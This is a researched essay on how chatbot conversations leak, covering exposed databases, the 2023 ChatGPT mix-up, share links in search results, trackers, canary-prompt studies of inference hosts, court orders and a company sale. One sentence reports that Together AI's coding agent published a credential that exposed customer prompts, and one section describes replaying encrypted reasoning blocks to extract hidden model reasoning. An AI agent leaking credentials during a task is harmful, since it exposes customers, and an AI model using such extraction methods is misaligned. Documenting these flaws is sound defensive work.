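In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database like this at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose chatbot had just become popular worldwide. *DeepSeek exposes sensitive data due to security oversight* reports that the database held over a million log lines, including users' chats and software keys, and that an intruder could have taken full control of it. Each line records a single event, so the figure isn't a count of conversations. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it.

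A year later, a researcher who goes by Harry found a much larger store of exposed data behind Chat & Ask AI, an app from the Turkish company Codeway. The app is a "wrapper" that passes users' messages to models from other companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google). Codeway kept the chat histories in Firebase, a Google service for app developers. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* explains that Firebase makes it easy by default for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and Codeway's settings let any such user into the stored data. The system never checked whether the person requesting a chat owned it, the check that protected Ann's address in the shoe shop's safer design.

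Harry said he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, including requests for help with suicide. He copied about a million messages from 60,000 users to analyse. His sample averages about 17 messages per user and his totals about 12, so the two are roughly consistent, but Codeway hasn't confirmed the totals. According to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026), the database also held data from people who used Codeway's other apps. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that Harry alerted Codeway on 20 January 2026 and that the company fixed the error across its apps within hours. Nobody outside Codeway knows how long the data had been exposed before that.

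The largest of these cases by volume came in October 2026. Researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found 17.6 million files in an open data store belonging to 302.ai, which sells access to many companies' models through one account. The files totaled 22.72 terabytes, of which about 22.3 were images, video and audio, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). The roughly 144,000 chat logs made up less than 1% of the files but were among the most sensitive, because some contained home addresses and dates of birth.

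Some of the logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer. The manufacturer's customers had probably never heard of 302.ai, so they couldn't judge how carefully it stored their messages. 302.ai took the files offline after Cybernews contacted the company. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had downloaded anything, and the case doesn't show a breach at the companies whose models 302.ai resells.

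Toys that talk to children have had the same problem. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) describes a web portal run by the toy company Bondu that let anyone with a Gmail account read more than 50,000 chat logs. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the researcher Sammy Azdoufal was able to reach 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active Eiliko robots.

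### How common open storage is

In January 2026, the security firm CovertLabs's Firehound project found exposed data in 196 of 198 iPhone apps, most of them AI apps, according to OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026).

The percentage means little unless we know how the 198 apps got onto the list. Firehound is a public register of apps that expose data, so apps without a problem are unlikely to be listed. Hackread, describing what appears to be the same researcher's work, reports the flaw in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he tested, or about 52%. Neither account explains how he picked the apps. If he started with apps that looked carelessly made, even 52% is too high for AI apps in general.

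The totals for Chat & Ask AI also vary. The OECD entry lists 406 million records from more than 18 million users, while Harry told 404 Media about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Records may include settings and files as well as messages, which could explain why the record and message totals differ, but not why the user totals do.

*Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) describes a larger scan that found a far lower rate among 159,041 apps built with Lovable, a service that turns a written description into working software.

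| Source | Apps exposing data | Share | Which apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, on Firehound | 196 of 198 | 99% | Apps on a register of exposed apps |
| Hackread | 103 of 200 | 52% | iPhone apps the researcher tested |
| Ganglani | About 4,000 of 159,041 | 2.5% | Apps built with Lovable |

The 2.5% could be too low for chat apps, because many people use Lovable for experiments that never hold anyone's data. The Lovable projects that did leak revealed passport scans and more than 200,000 private messages. None of the three figures measures the chance that a popular chat app is exposing its users' data. To estimate that, researchers would need to sample apps at random and weight them by number of users, because a leak from one app like Chat & Ask AI matters more than leaks from thousands of abandoned projects.

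A count of apps without a login is even harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026) reports that, without signing in, the firm Claroc could open more than 35,000 apps made with Grok Build. Some exposed sensitive records about workers and companies. But some apps, such as a recipe calculator, don't need a login, so the total isn't a count of leaks.

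### When one user receives another's data

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users opened their chat history and saw the titles of strangers' conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to the software that connected its servers to a *cache*, a fast temporary store of user information. Many users' requests shared the same connections to the cache. If Ann and Ben were both using ChatGPT, the mix-up could happen like this:

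1. Ann opens ChatGPT, and the server asks the cache for her chat list.
2. The server cancels the request after sending it but before receiving the answer.
3. The cache answers anyway, and Ann's list stays waiting on the connection.
4. Ben's request uses the same connection, and the server gives him the waiting answer.

Usually the waiting answer was the wrong kind of data for the next request, so the second user got an error. Ben saw Ann's list only if he had asked for a list too. The bug rarely mattered until OpenAI made a change that morning that caused many more cancelled requests.

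Some users may also have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. OpenAI later found that the bug might have exposed payment details for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These details included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI fixed the connection software and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it.

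In October 2026, researchers at the security company Parameter found a way for an attacker to read other people's ChatGPT conversations. Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, explains that the attacker could publish a specially made conversation through the ordinary share feature. If someone signed in to ChatGPT opened the link, the attacker's code ran with that person's access. It could list their conversations, read private ones and send the text to an outside server. The flaw was in the web page that displays chats, not in the model.

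Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October, and OpenAI fixed it on 26 October, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) ("ChatGPT could leak private chats through a single link"). The researchers had tested it only on their own accounts. OpenAI paid them $5,000, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, considers a bit cheap for such a serious flaw. InternetUA repeats the researchers' advice to open shared chats from unknown sources in a private browser window without signing in, so that code like this has no account to use.

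### Passwords inside encrypted reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers usually hide that text from users. When a developer's software uses such a model, the provider may send the software this reasoning as an encrypted block. The software sends the block back with the next message, so the provider doesn't have to store it.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that outsiders could read these blocks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The encryption was not broken, but it didn't tie a block to the account or conversation that produced it, so someone else could submit the block to the same provider and get a less protected model to write out its contents.

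This mattered because programmers often publish records of their sessions with AI agents. The researchers collected 6,708 public sessions and decoded 315,320 blocks. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained private information, but 4.9% of the sessions had at least one such block. In sessions from real users, rather than test runs with invented people, the researchers recovered 33 passwords and 62 access keys for other software.

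Removing secrets from the visible text before publishing it did not always help. Of 704 sensitive items found in hidden reasoning from real users' conversations, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible text. Some may have come from the model's memory of the user. Panfilov and colleagues also found that a request to clean up a session could add secrets to the hidden reasoning, because the model listed the passwords it had to remove there.

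These counts are approximate, because an AI model flagged the private items and the researchers had no original reasoning to compare with the decoded text. The attacks stopped working after the researchers informed the providers. The people at risk were mainly programmers who had published their logs. They should still replace any password that appeared in a session, because someone else may have read the blocks before then. A ChatGPT user who never published such a log was not exposed in this way.

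### Shared chats in search results

When a user shares a chat, the provider puts a copy on a web page with a long, random address. The address is hard to guess, but anyone who has it can usually read the page. A search engine can also list the page if it finds the address and the provider hasn't opted the page out of search results.

In 2025, ChatGPT showed a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable" to people who were sharing a chat. Smaller text underneath explained that the chat could appear in web searches. At the end of July, *Fast Company* reported finding about 4,500 shared chats through Google, some with details that could identify the person. Many of these users may not have read the smaller text or understood that "discoverable" meant that strangers could find the chat.

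OpenAI removed the option within a day or so. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the option gave people too many chances to share things by accident. The company also worked with search engines to remove the shared pages from their results. By then, a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared conversations, and removing the pages from search results didn't delete those copies.

Grok users got less warning than ChatGPT users. In August 2025, *Forbes* found that search engines had listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Pressing the share button created a page that search engines could find, but the app didn't tell users this or give them a checkbox to control it. Someone who wanted to send a chat to one friend therefore made it public. xAI announced no change comparable to OpenAI's at the time.

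Almost a year later, Claude had a similar problem. IBTimes UK's *Claude AI-Shared Erotic Role-Play and Legal Advice Surfaced on Google* (2026) describes the chats as private, but users had chosen to share them, presumably with someone they knew.

A website can ask search engines not to visit a shared page, or it can add a "noindex" tag that asks them not to list it. Doing both can fail to keep the page out of search results, because a search engine that doesn't visit the page won't see the tag and may still list the address if another site links to it.

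ChatGPT users can find their old share links under data controls in the settings and delete them there, individually or all at once.

### What was exposed, copied and misused

Exposure alone doesn't show that a stranger read anything. The table also includes an earlier case involving Muah.AI, a site for sexual conversations with AI companions, because it is one of the few cases with reports of harm.

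| Case | What outsiders could reach | Who is known to have copied or seen it | Reported harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT mix-up, 2023 | Chat titles, some first messages and payment details | Other users saw some titles | None confirmed |
| Muah.AI, 2024 | 1.9 million email addresses, with users' prompts | A hacker took the database | Reports of extortion |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Over a million log lines | Wiz's researchers saw the data | None confirmed |
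| Shared ChatGPT chats, 2025 | Pages that users had made public | A researcher collected nearly 100,000 | None confirmed |
| Chat & Ask AI, 2026 | 300 million messages, by the researcher's count | The researcher copied about a million | None confirmed |
| 302.ai, 2026 | 17.6 million files | Cybernews examined the files | None confirmed |

In most of these cases, the only outsiders known to have seen the data are the people who reported the exposure. As with planted text, unnoticed thefts would show up only in a company's own logs, and a company that left its database open may not have kept good logs.

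Harm is also hard to trace. The Muah.AI data was well suited to blackmail because it linked sexual fantasies to email addresses, many of which contained real names. Blackmail victims have strong reasons to stay quiet, and someone who receives a convincing scam message about their debts can't easily tell whether the details came from a chatbot, a shop or a bank. There are probably more victims than have been confirmed, but there is no good basis for estimating how many more.

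### Large providers and small apps

The companies that left storage open were small ones and DeepSeek, which had grown very quickly. None of these cases involved a chat database left open by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. ChatGPT's faults were less basic, such as an error in the timing of cancelled requests, and OpenAI fixed the most recent one eight days after the report. Large providers can afford security teams and can pay outsiders who find flaws.

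Some of the difference may come from what researchers can inspect. Anyone can search the internet for open databases, and one tool can test hundreds of apps, but outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's internal systems in the same way. Large companies can also make basic mistakes, as Meta did when its Instagram support tool sent password reset links to addresses it hadn't checked. A fault in ChatGPT can also affect far more people than one in most small apps.

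Still, the evidence favours using a provider's own app over an unfamiliar wrapper. A patient who reaches Claude through Chat & Ask AI depends on both Anthropic's security and Codeway's. Even if Anthropic deleted its copy of the conversation on time, the other copy would remain in Codeway's database.

### What companies have to report

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, includes accidents in its definition of a personal data breach. If a security failure leads to unauthorised access to personal data, the company responsible must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected without undue delay. The fine for failing to notify can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

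The company that decides why and how to use the data has to notify the regulator. A company that only stores or processes data for another business has to inform that business. If the doll manufacturer in the 302.ai case had European customers, it may therefore have had to notify a regulator about a database it didn't run.

The United States has no general federal breach notification law. Every state has its own, and most cover only listed types of information, such as a name together with a social security number or bank details. Some states, including California, add medical information. A chat in which someone confesses to an affair could fall outside all of these lists. Many state laws also require notice only if an unauthorised person acquired the data or probably did, so a company that finds no sign of copying may conclude that it has nothing to report. California now gives companies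 30 days to tell residents about a breach its law covers.

Share links fit these laws poorly. When a user ticks a box to make a chat public, the company can argue that its security didn't fail. That argument is weaker for Grok, whose users had no reason to expect their chats to appear in search engines.

Regulators have rarely punished a company for a chatbot breach. South Korea's privacy regulator found that the March 2023 mix-up had affected 687 people in the country. It fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about $2,800, for not reporting the mix-up within the 24 hours that Korean rules then allowed.

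Italy's regulator went much further. It blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, citing the mix-up among other concerns, and lifted the block about a month later, after OpenAI had made changes. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million on several grounds, including failure to notify it of the breach and the lack of a proper legal basis for training on personal data. A court in Rome later annulled the fine, so only South Korea's $2,800 penalty remains in effect.

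## Who else receives a conversation

Breach laws apply when a company's security fails, but a chat can reach advertising companies, contractors, employers and courts even when the product works as its makers intended. It can also reach strangers if one of the chatbot's suppliers breaks its promises or loses the data.

### Trackers on the page

Most commercial websites load trackers, small programs that other companies supply to record what visitors do. Site owners use them to count visitors and see which adverts work. When someone views a page, a tracker usually sends its supplier the page's address and its title, such as "Men's Running Shoes" on a shop's website.

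Many chatbot websites use the same trackers, but they make page titles out of what the user typed. Suppose the patient asks a chatbot's website about an abnormal liver test:

1. The patient signs up, and a tracker copies the email address from the form and sends it to the tracker's owner.
2. The patient asks the question, and the site's software names the chat "Abnormal liver test results".
3. The software also makes that name the title of the page.
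4. The patient opens another chat and later returns to this one. The tracker counts a new page view and sends the title.
5. If both transfers carry the same cookie, an identifier stored in the browser, the tracker's owner can connect the liver test to the email address.

Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (*Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) looked for such transfers on 42 chatbot websites between 6 and 20 May 2026. Twenty-five were popular general-purpose chatbots, and 17 specialised in education, health or law. The researchers created accounts, asked a routine question and a more sensitive one in separate chats, and switched between the two. They recorded everything the browser sent and searched it for the exact prompts and titles.

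They then used a modified browser that logs every operation a page's scripts perform. On nine of the general-purpose sites, they ran separate sessions for submitting a prompt, opening an earlier chat, deleting a chat, scrolling and clicking an unrelated button. This let them match each transfer to the action that caused it and to the text the tracker had read.

Six of the nine sites sent out the prompt or chat title as soon as the user submitted a question. All nine sent the title when the user reopened an earlier chat, so a test that stopped after one question would have missed three sites. On Writesonic, deleting a chat also sent its title to Google.

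Whole prompts also leaked in other ways. You.com put the user's question in the page's web address, which trackers routinely collect. ZenoChat and Writesonic used a Microsoft tool that lets site owners replay a visitor's session, and it copied the question from the box where the user had typed it.

| Type of chatbot | Tested | Sent titles to trackers | Sent prompts word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
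| General-purpose | 25 | 13 | 4 |
| Education | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Health | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Legal | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The published totals are 21 sites for titles and nine for prompts. Both include a service called iAsk twice, once under education and once under health, where the researchers placed its companion mode. Without the duplicate, the totals are 20 and eight.

Health chatbots did better than the others. Only one failed, but it sent trackers a message about anxiety and poor sleep, along with the user's email address in readable form. Education and legal sites mostly sent a *hash*, a scrambled version of the address. This gives little protection from a large advertising company, because the same address always produces the same hash, so a company that already knows the address can recognise the hash.

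Of the 21 sites in the published total, 19 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and 15 sent both the address and something from the chat to the same company. AI Lawyer sent both in the same request, to Meta and to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. ChatGPT sent titles to Meta and email addresses to Google, so neither company received both.

OpenAI and xAI removed the trackers from ChatGPT and Grok during the study. The researchers notified the other companies. TheLawGPT fixed the problem, four companies passed the report to their staff, and two acknowledged it. The paper mentions no reply from the remaining 11.

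Twelve of the general-purpose sites, including Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, sent no titles or prompts to outside trackers in these tests. But the researchers didn't count transfers within a company, so Gemini would have passed even if Google's own advertising tools had received every title. They also accepted all cookies, connected from the eastern United States and ran only one session for each set-up. Someone who refuses cookies may get a different result.

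*Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of 20 chatbots published a month before these tests, reported that 17 shared some information with another company and 15 shared chat addresses or identifiers. It also reported that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the full text of conversations to Microsoft. Bekos and colleagues didn't find any of the three sending prompts, but the sites may have changed in between. These studies are therefore better evidence of how common the practice is than of which site is safe today.

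The phrase "leaking conversations" overstates many of these findings. In *LeakyLM*, ndurner criticizes another group's investigation for this, since its evidence against ChatGPT and Claude concerned data such as chat addresses, titles and email addresses. A tracker that receives a chat's address can't necessarily open the chat, but a title such as "Abnormal liver test results" can be revealing by itself.

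None of these studies could observe what Google or Meta did with the text. Users have sued OpenAI and Perplexity over trackers, and those cases may produce some answers. A browser or extension that blocks trackers would have stopped the transfers that Bekos and colleagues found.

### The companies that run the model

Many apps pay a hosting company to run the model, or send requests to a router, a service that passes each one to one of several hosts. Every company that handles a request can read the whole prompt and the reply.

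Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that an intrusion at one such host, Fireworks AI, exposed some people's chats with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking app.

The security company Dragos investigated these hidden suppliers between July and November 2026. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that Dragos planted canaries in two million prompts and found three breached providers, theft of prompts and ignored privacy settings. The canaries in each prompt were a web link and login details that appeared nowhere else, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, which nobody had an honest reason to use. If someone logged in with a key, Dragos could look up the only prompt that had contained it, along with the provider, route and privacy setting for that prompt.

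If every prompt had carried the same key, a login would have shown only that somebody had read one of them. A unique key identifies the prompt, but several companies may have handled that prompt. Researchers can narrow the search by comparing routes, as in this invented example:

| Key | Route | Did anyone use the key? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Router 1, then host X | Yes |
| B | Router 1, then host Y | No |
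| C | Router 2, then host X | Yes |
| D | Router 2, then host Y | No |

Both routers delivered a prompt to host Y without a leak, so host X is the most likely source. A coincidence would be much less likely with thousands of prompts than with four.

KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that none of the three hosts knew about the intruders until Dragos told them. In the largest case, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one host during a few short periods in late October. The requests included a couple of hundred keys, and the attackers tried some of these within hours. Dragos thinks the attackers were copying requests as they arrived, because the host had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model processed them. Constantin's *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026) adds that real customers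 were using the same systems, and that Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied their prompts too.

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, where requests go to the cheapest seller, some sellers had switched on logging and kept customers' prompts. Someone on a home internet connection in France tried by hand to log in to Dragos's test servers with passwords taken from two prompts.

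Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab, which it didn't name, had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It opened the links in about two thirds of the prompts marked for zero data retention or no data collection. An automatic visit may be only a security check. But 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and people opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters, so somebody must have kept at least the full link.

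MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, has said that its security software extracted links from customers' requests, stored the links and opened some. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax found no sign that outsiders had received prompts or replies. It has turned the software off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored links.

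### What the experiment can't measure

Dragos sells security products, and alarming results help to sell them. But other companies have confirmed parts of its account or acted on it. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announces that the company dropped three providers and removed the zero data retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's version of one model). OpenRouter removed some of the labels only as a precaution, and says the findings did not show any breach of OpenRouter itself.

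Together AI, another host, disclosed that an intruder had downloaded customers' prompts from June and July. Faisal (2026) explains in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company had kept the prompts for software testing, and that its AI coding agent then published a credential that gave access to them. The stolen prompts included five of the researchers' decoy credentials. The incident resembles the earliest breach in Dragos's account, which dates from mid-July, but Dragos hasn't named the host.

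Reports call the services that Dragos tested "widely used" without naming them, and the summary of the incidents on anoni.net doesn't name any that passed. Even if no one tried the key in a prompt, the service might not be secure, because a thief could have copied the prompt without using the key.

The results also don't give a meaningful leak rate. A couple of hundred stolen keys among nearly two million prompts is about one in 10,000, but that number depends on how many prompts Dragos happened to send while the attackers were watching. A real customer of that host during those hours may have had everything they sent stolen, while customers of other hosts lost nothing.

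The results are also limited evidence about the ordinary ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini apps, because the thefts were at hosting companies and much of the other trouble came from routers and resellers, which mainly serve software developers. According to Dragos, users are least exposed when they go directly to the company that provides the service. Even then, its tests recorded large US providers returning to open links after a request, so some processing continues after the reply.

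### A promise the user can't check

Customers have to take a provider's promise of zero data retention on trust, because they get the same reply whether the provider deletes their prompt or secretly keeps it. A canary, which is a unique string planted in a prompt, can expose a broken promise if it later turns up elsewhere. But even if customers plant many canaries and none turn up, that doesn't prove the provider deleted the prompts.

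McDaniel (2026) points out in *Dragos Canary Study* that the promise may also cover only the first company that receives the prompt. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells software that stops passwords from leaving a laptop, but the weakness exists regardless. An intruder can also copy a prompt while the host is processing it, before there is anything to delete.

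Zero data retention is still worth having because, if a provider keeps the promise, a later intruder, court or buyer will find nothing. But it is mostly available to businesses and developers. The closest option for a patient with a personal ChatGPT account is a temporary chat, which OpenAI may still store for a time.

Hardware-isolated processing, also called confidential computing, lets a user's app check which software will read a prompt before sending it. The host computer's processor sets aside a protected area of memory that the host's staff and other programs shouldn't be able to read, and signs a statement that identifies the software in that area. The app verifies the signature, compares the software with a version that outsiders can inspect, and encrypts the prompt so that only this software can read it. If the inspected version doesn't store prompts, the user has better evidence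 that the prompt won't be stored than a privacy policy provides.

The signed statement confirms which software is running, but the software may still have flaws. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack on a company that offers such processing. An intruder used a flaw in the program that runs the models to gain control of one server. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. A prompt must be unencrypted for the model to process it, so a flaw inside the protected area can expose it.

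### Staff, contractors and employers

OpenAI allows some staff and contractors to read chats for purposes such as investigating abuse. Google also uses human reviewers for Gemini. In its privacy notice, Google tells users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and says it can keep a reviewed chat, separated from the user's account, for up to three years even if the user deletes the chat. In 2025, contractors who rated conversations with Meta's chatbot told *Business Insider* that they often saw names, contact details and photographs.

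The Tom's Guide headline *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* is therefore accurate, but without figures from the companies, nobody outside them can say how likely it is that a person has read a particular chat.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it also sends conversations about plans to hurt other people to a team of specialist reviewers, who may contact the police. Six months later, critics attacked the company for not having contacted the police about an account it banned in June 2025. The account's owner had gone on to carry out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Stricter reporting might prevent such attacks, but it would also expose more innocent people's chats to reviewers and police.

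At work, the employer may control the account. On Claude's and ChatGPT's business plans, administrators may be able to see chats and files, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026), which draws on the *Washington Post*. An employee who uses a work account to ask about a difficult manager or a medical leave could be writing something the company can read. Work accounts may have stronger protection than personal ones against chats being used to train the provider's model, but this doesn't stop the employer from reading them. Using a personal account on a work laptop may not keep chats private from the employer either, since some employers also monitor the device.

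### Courts and police

Tech Times UK reports that the *Washington Post* found a dozen recent legal proceedings in which chatbot conversations appeared in public court records. In many of them, investigators had taken the chats from the user's phone or computer rather than from the AI company. A company's deletion policy does little to protect chats that can still be opened on the user's device.

The largest known court-ordered transfer involved people who weren't suspected of anything. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and the newspaper and other publishers wanted users' chats as evidence of how ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. For some months, chats that users deleted disappeared from their accounts but stayed in OpenAI's storage.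 OpenAI no longer had to keep new chats after that September. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or developers with zero data retention.

Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million consumer conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. He accepted that users had a privacy interest, but thought that removing identifying details and applying the court's confidentiality rules protected it sufficiently. He also distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls, because users had chosen to send their messages to OpenAI.

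Under these protections, the chats went to lawyers with restrictions and not onto the internet. But software that removes names can still leave a person identifiable if they mention an unusual job, a small town and an illness in the same message. Users also had little chance to object, because nobody told them individually whether their chats were in the sample.

*Attorney-client privilege* normally prevents an opponent from demanding someone's conversations with their lawyer, but it usually doesn't cover conversations with a chatbot. In *United States v. Heppner*, an executive facing fraud charges had used Claude to prepare material about his defence, and federal agents seized the documents. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that prosecutors could use them. He reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy gave the defendant no reason to expect confidentiality.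 The defendant's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude, and Rakoff left open whether the result would have been different if they had.

A federal magistrate judge in Michigan was more protective the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, refusing to make a plaintiff who was representing herself hand over her work with ChatGPT. He relied on a different rule, the *work-product doctrine*, which protects material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. In his view, ChatGPT was a tool, and using it wasn't the same as giving the material to an opponent. Neither ruling binds courts elsewhere, so a person who discusses a lawsuit with a chatbot can't be sure that the conversation will stay out of the case.

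### A buyer of the company

A chatbot company can sell its users' stored conversations along with the rest of the business. US bankruptcy law limits sales of personal data that would break the company's privacy policy, but many policies expressly allow a transfer to a new owner.

Character.AI, where users hold long and often intimate conversations with invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company was once worth more than $1 billion and had faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, according to Futurism. The attorneys general of 42 states objected to the sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported in November. Users who confided in a character under one company's rules have no say in who buys the company or what the buyer wants the chats for.

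In early December, Character.AI announced that a bidder had won the auction for its platform with an offer of more than $32 million. The sale still needs the court's approval. Under the deal, the service will continue and users' data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Adults who don't want the new owner to have their chats would have to delete them before the transfer and trust that the company had no other copy.
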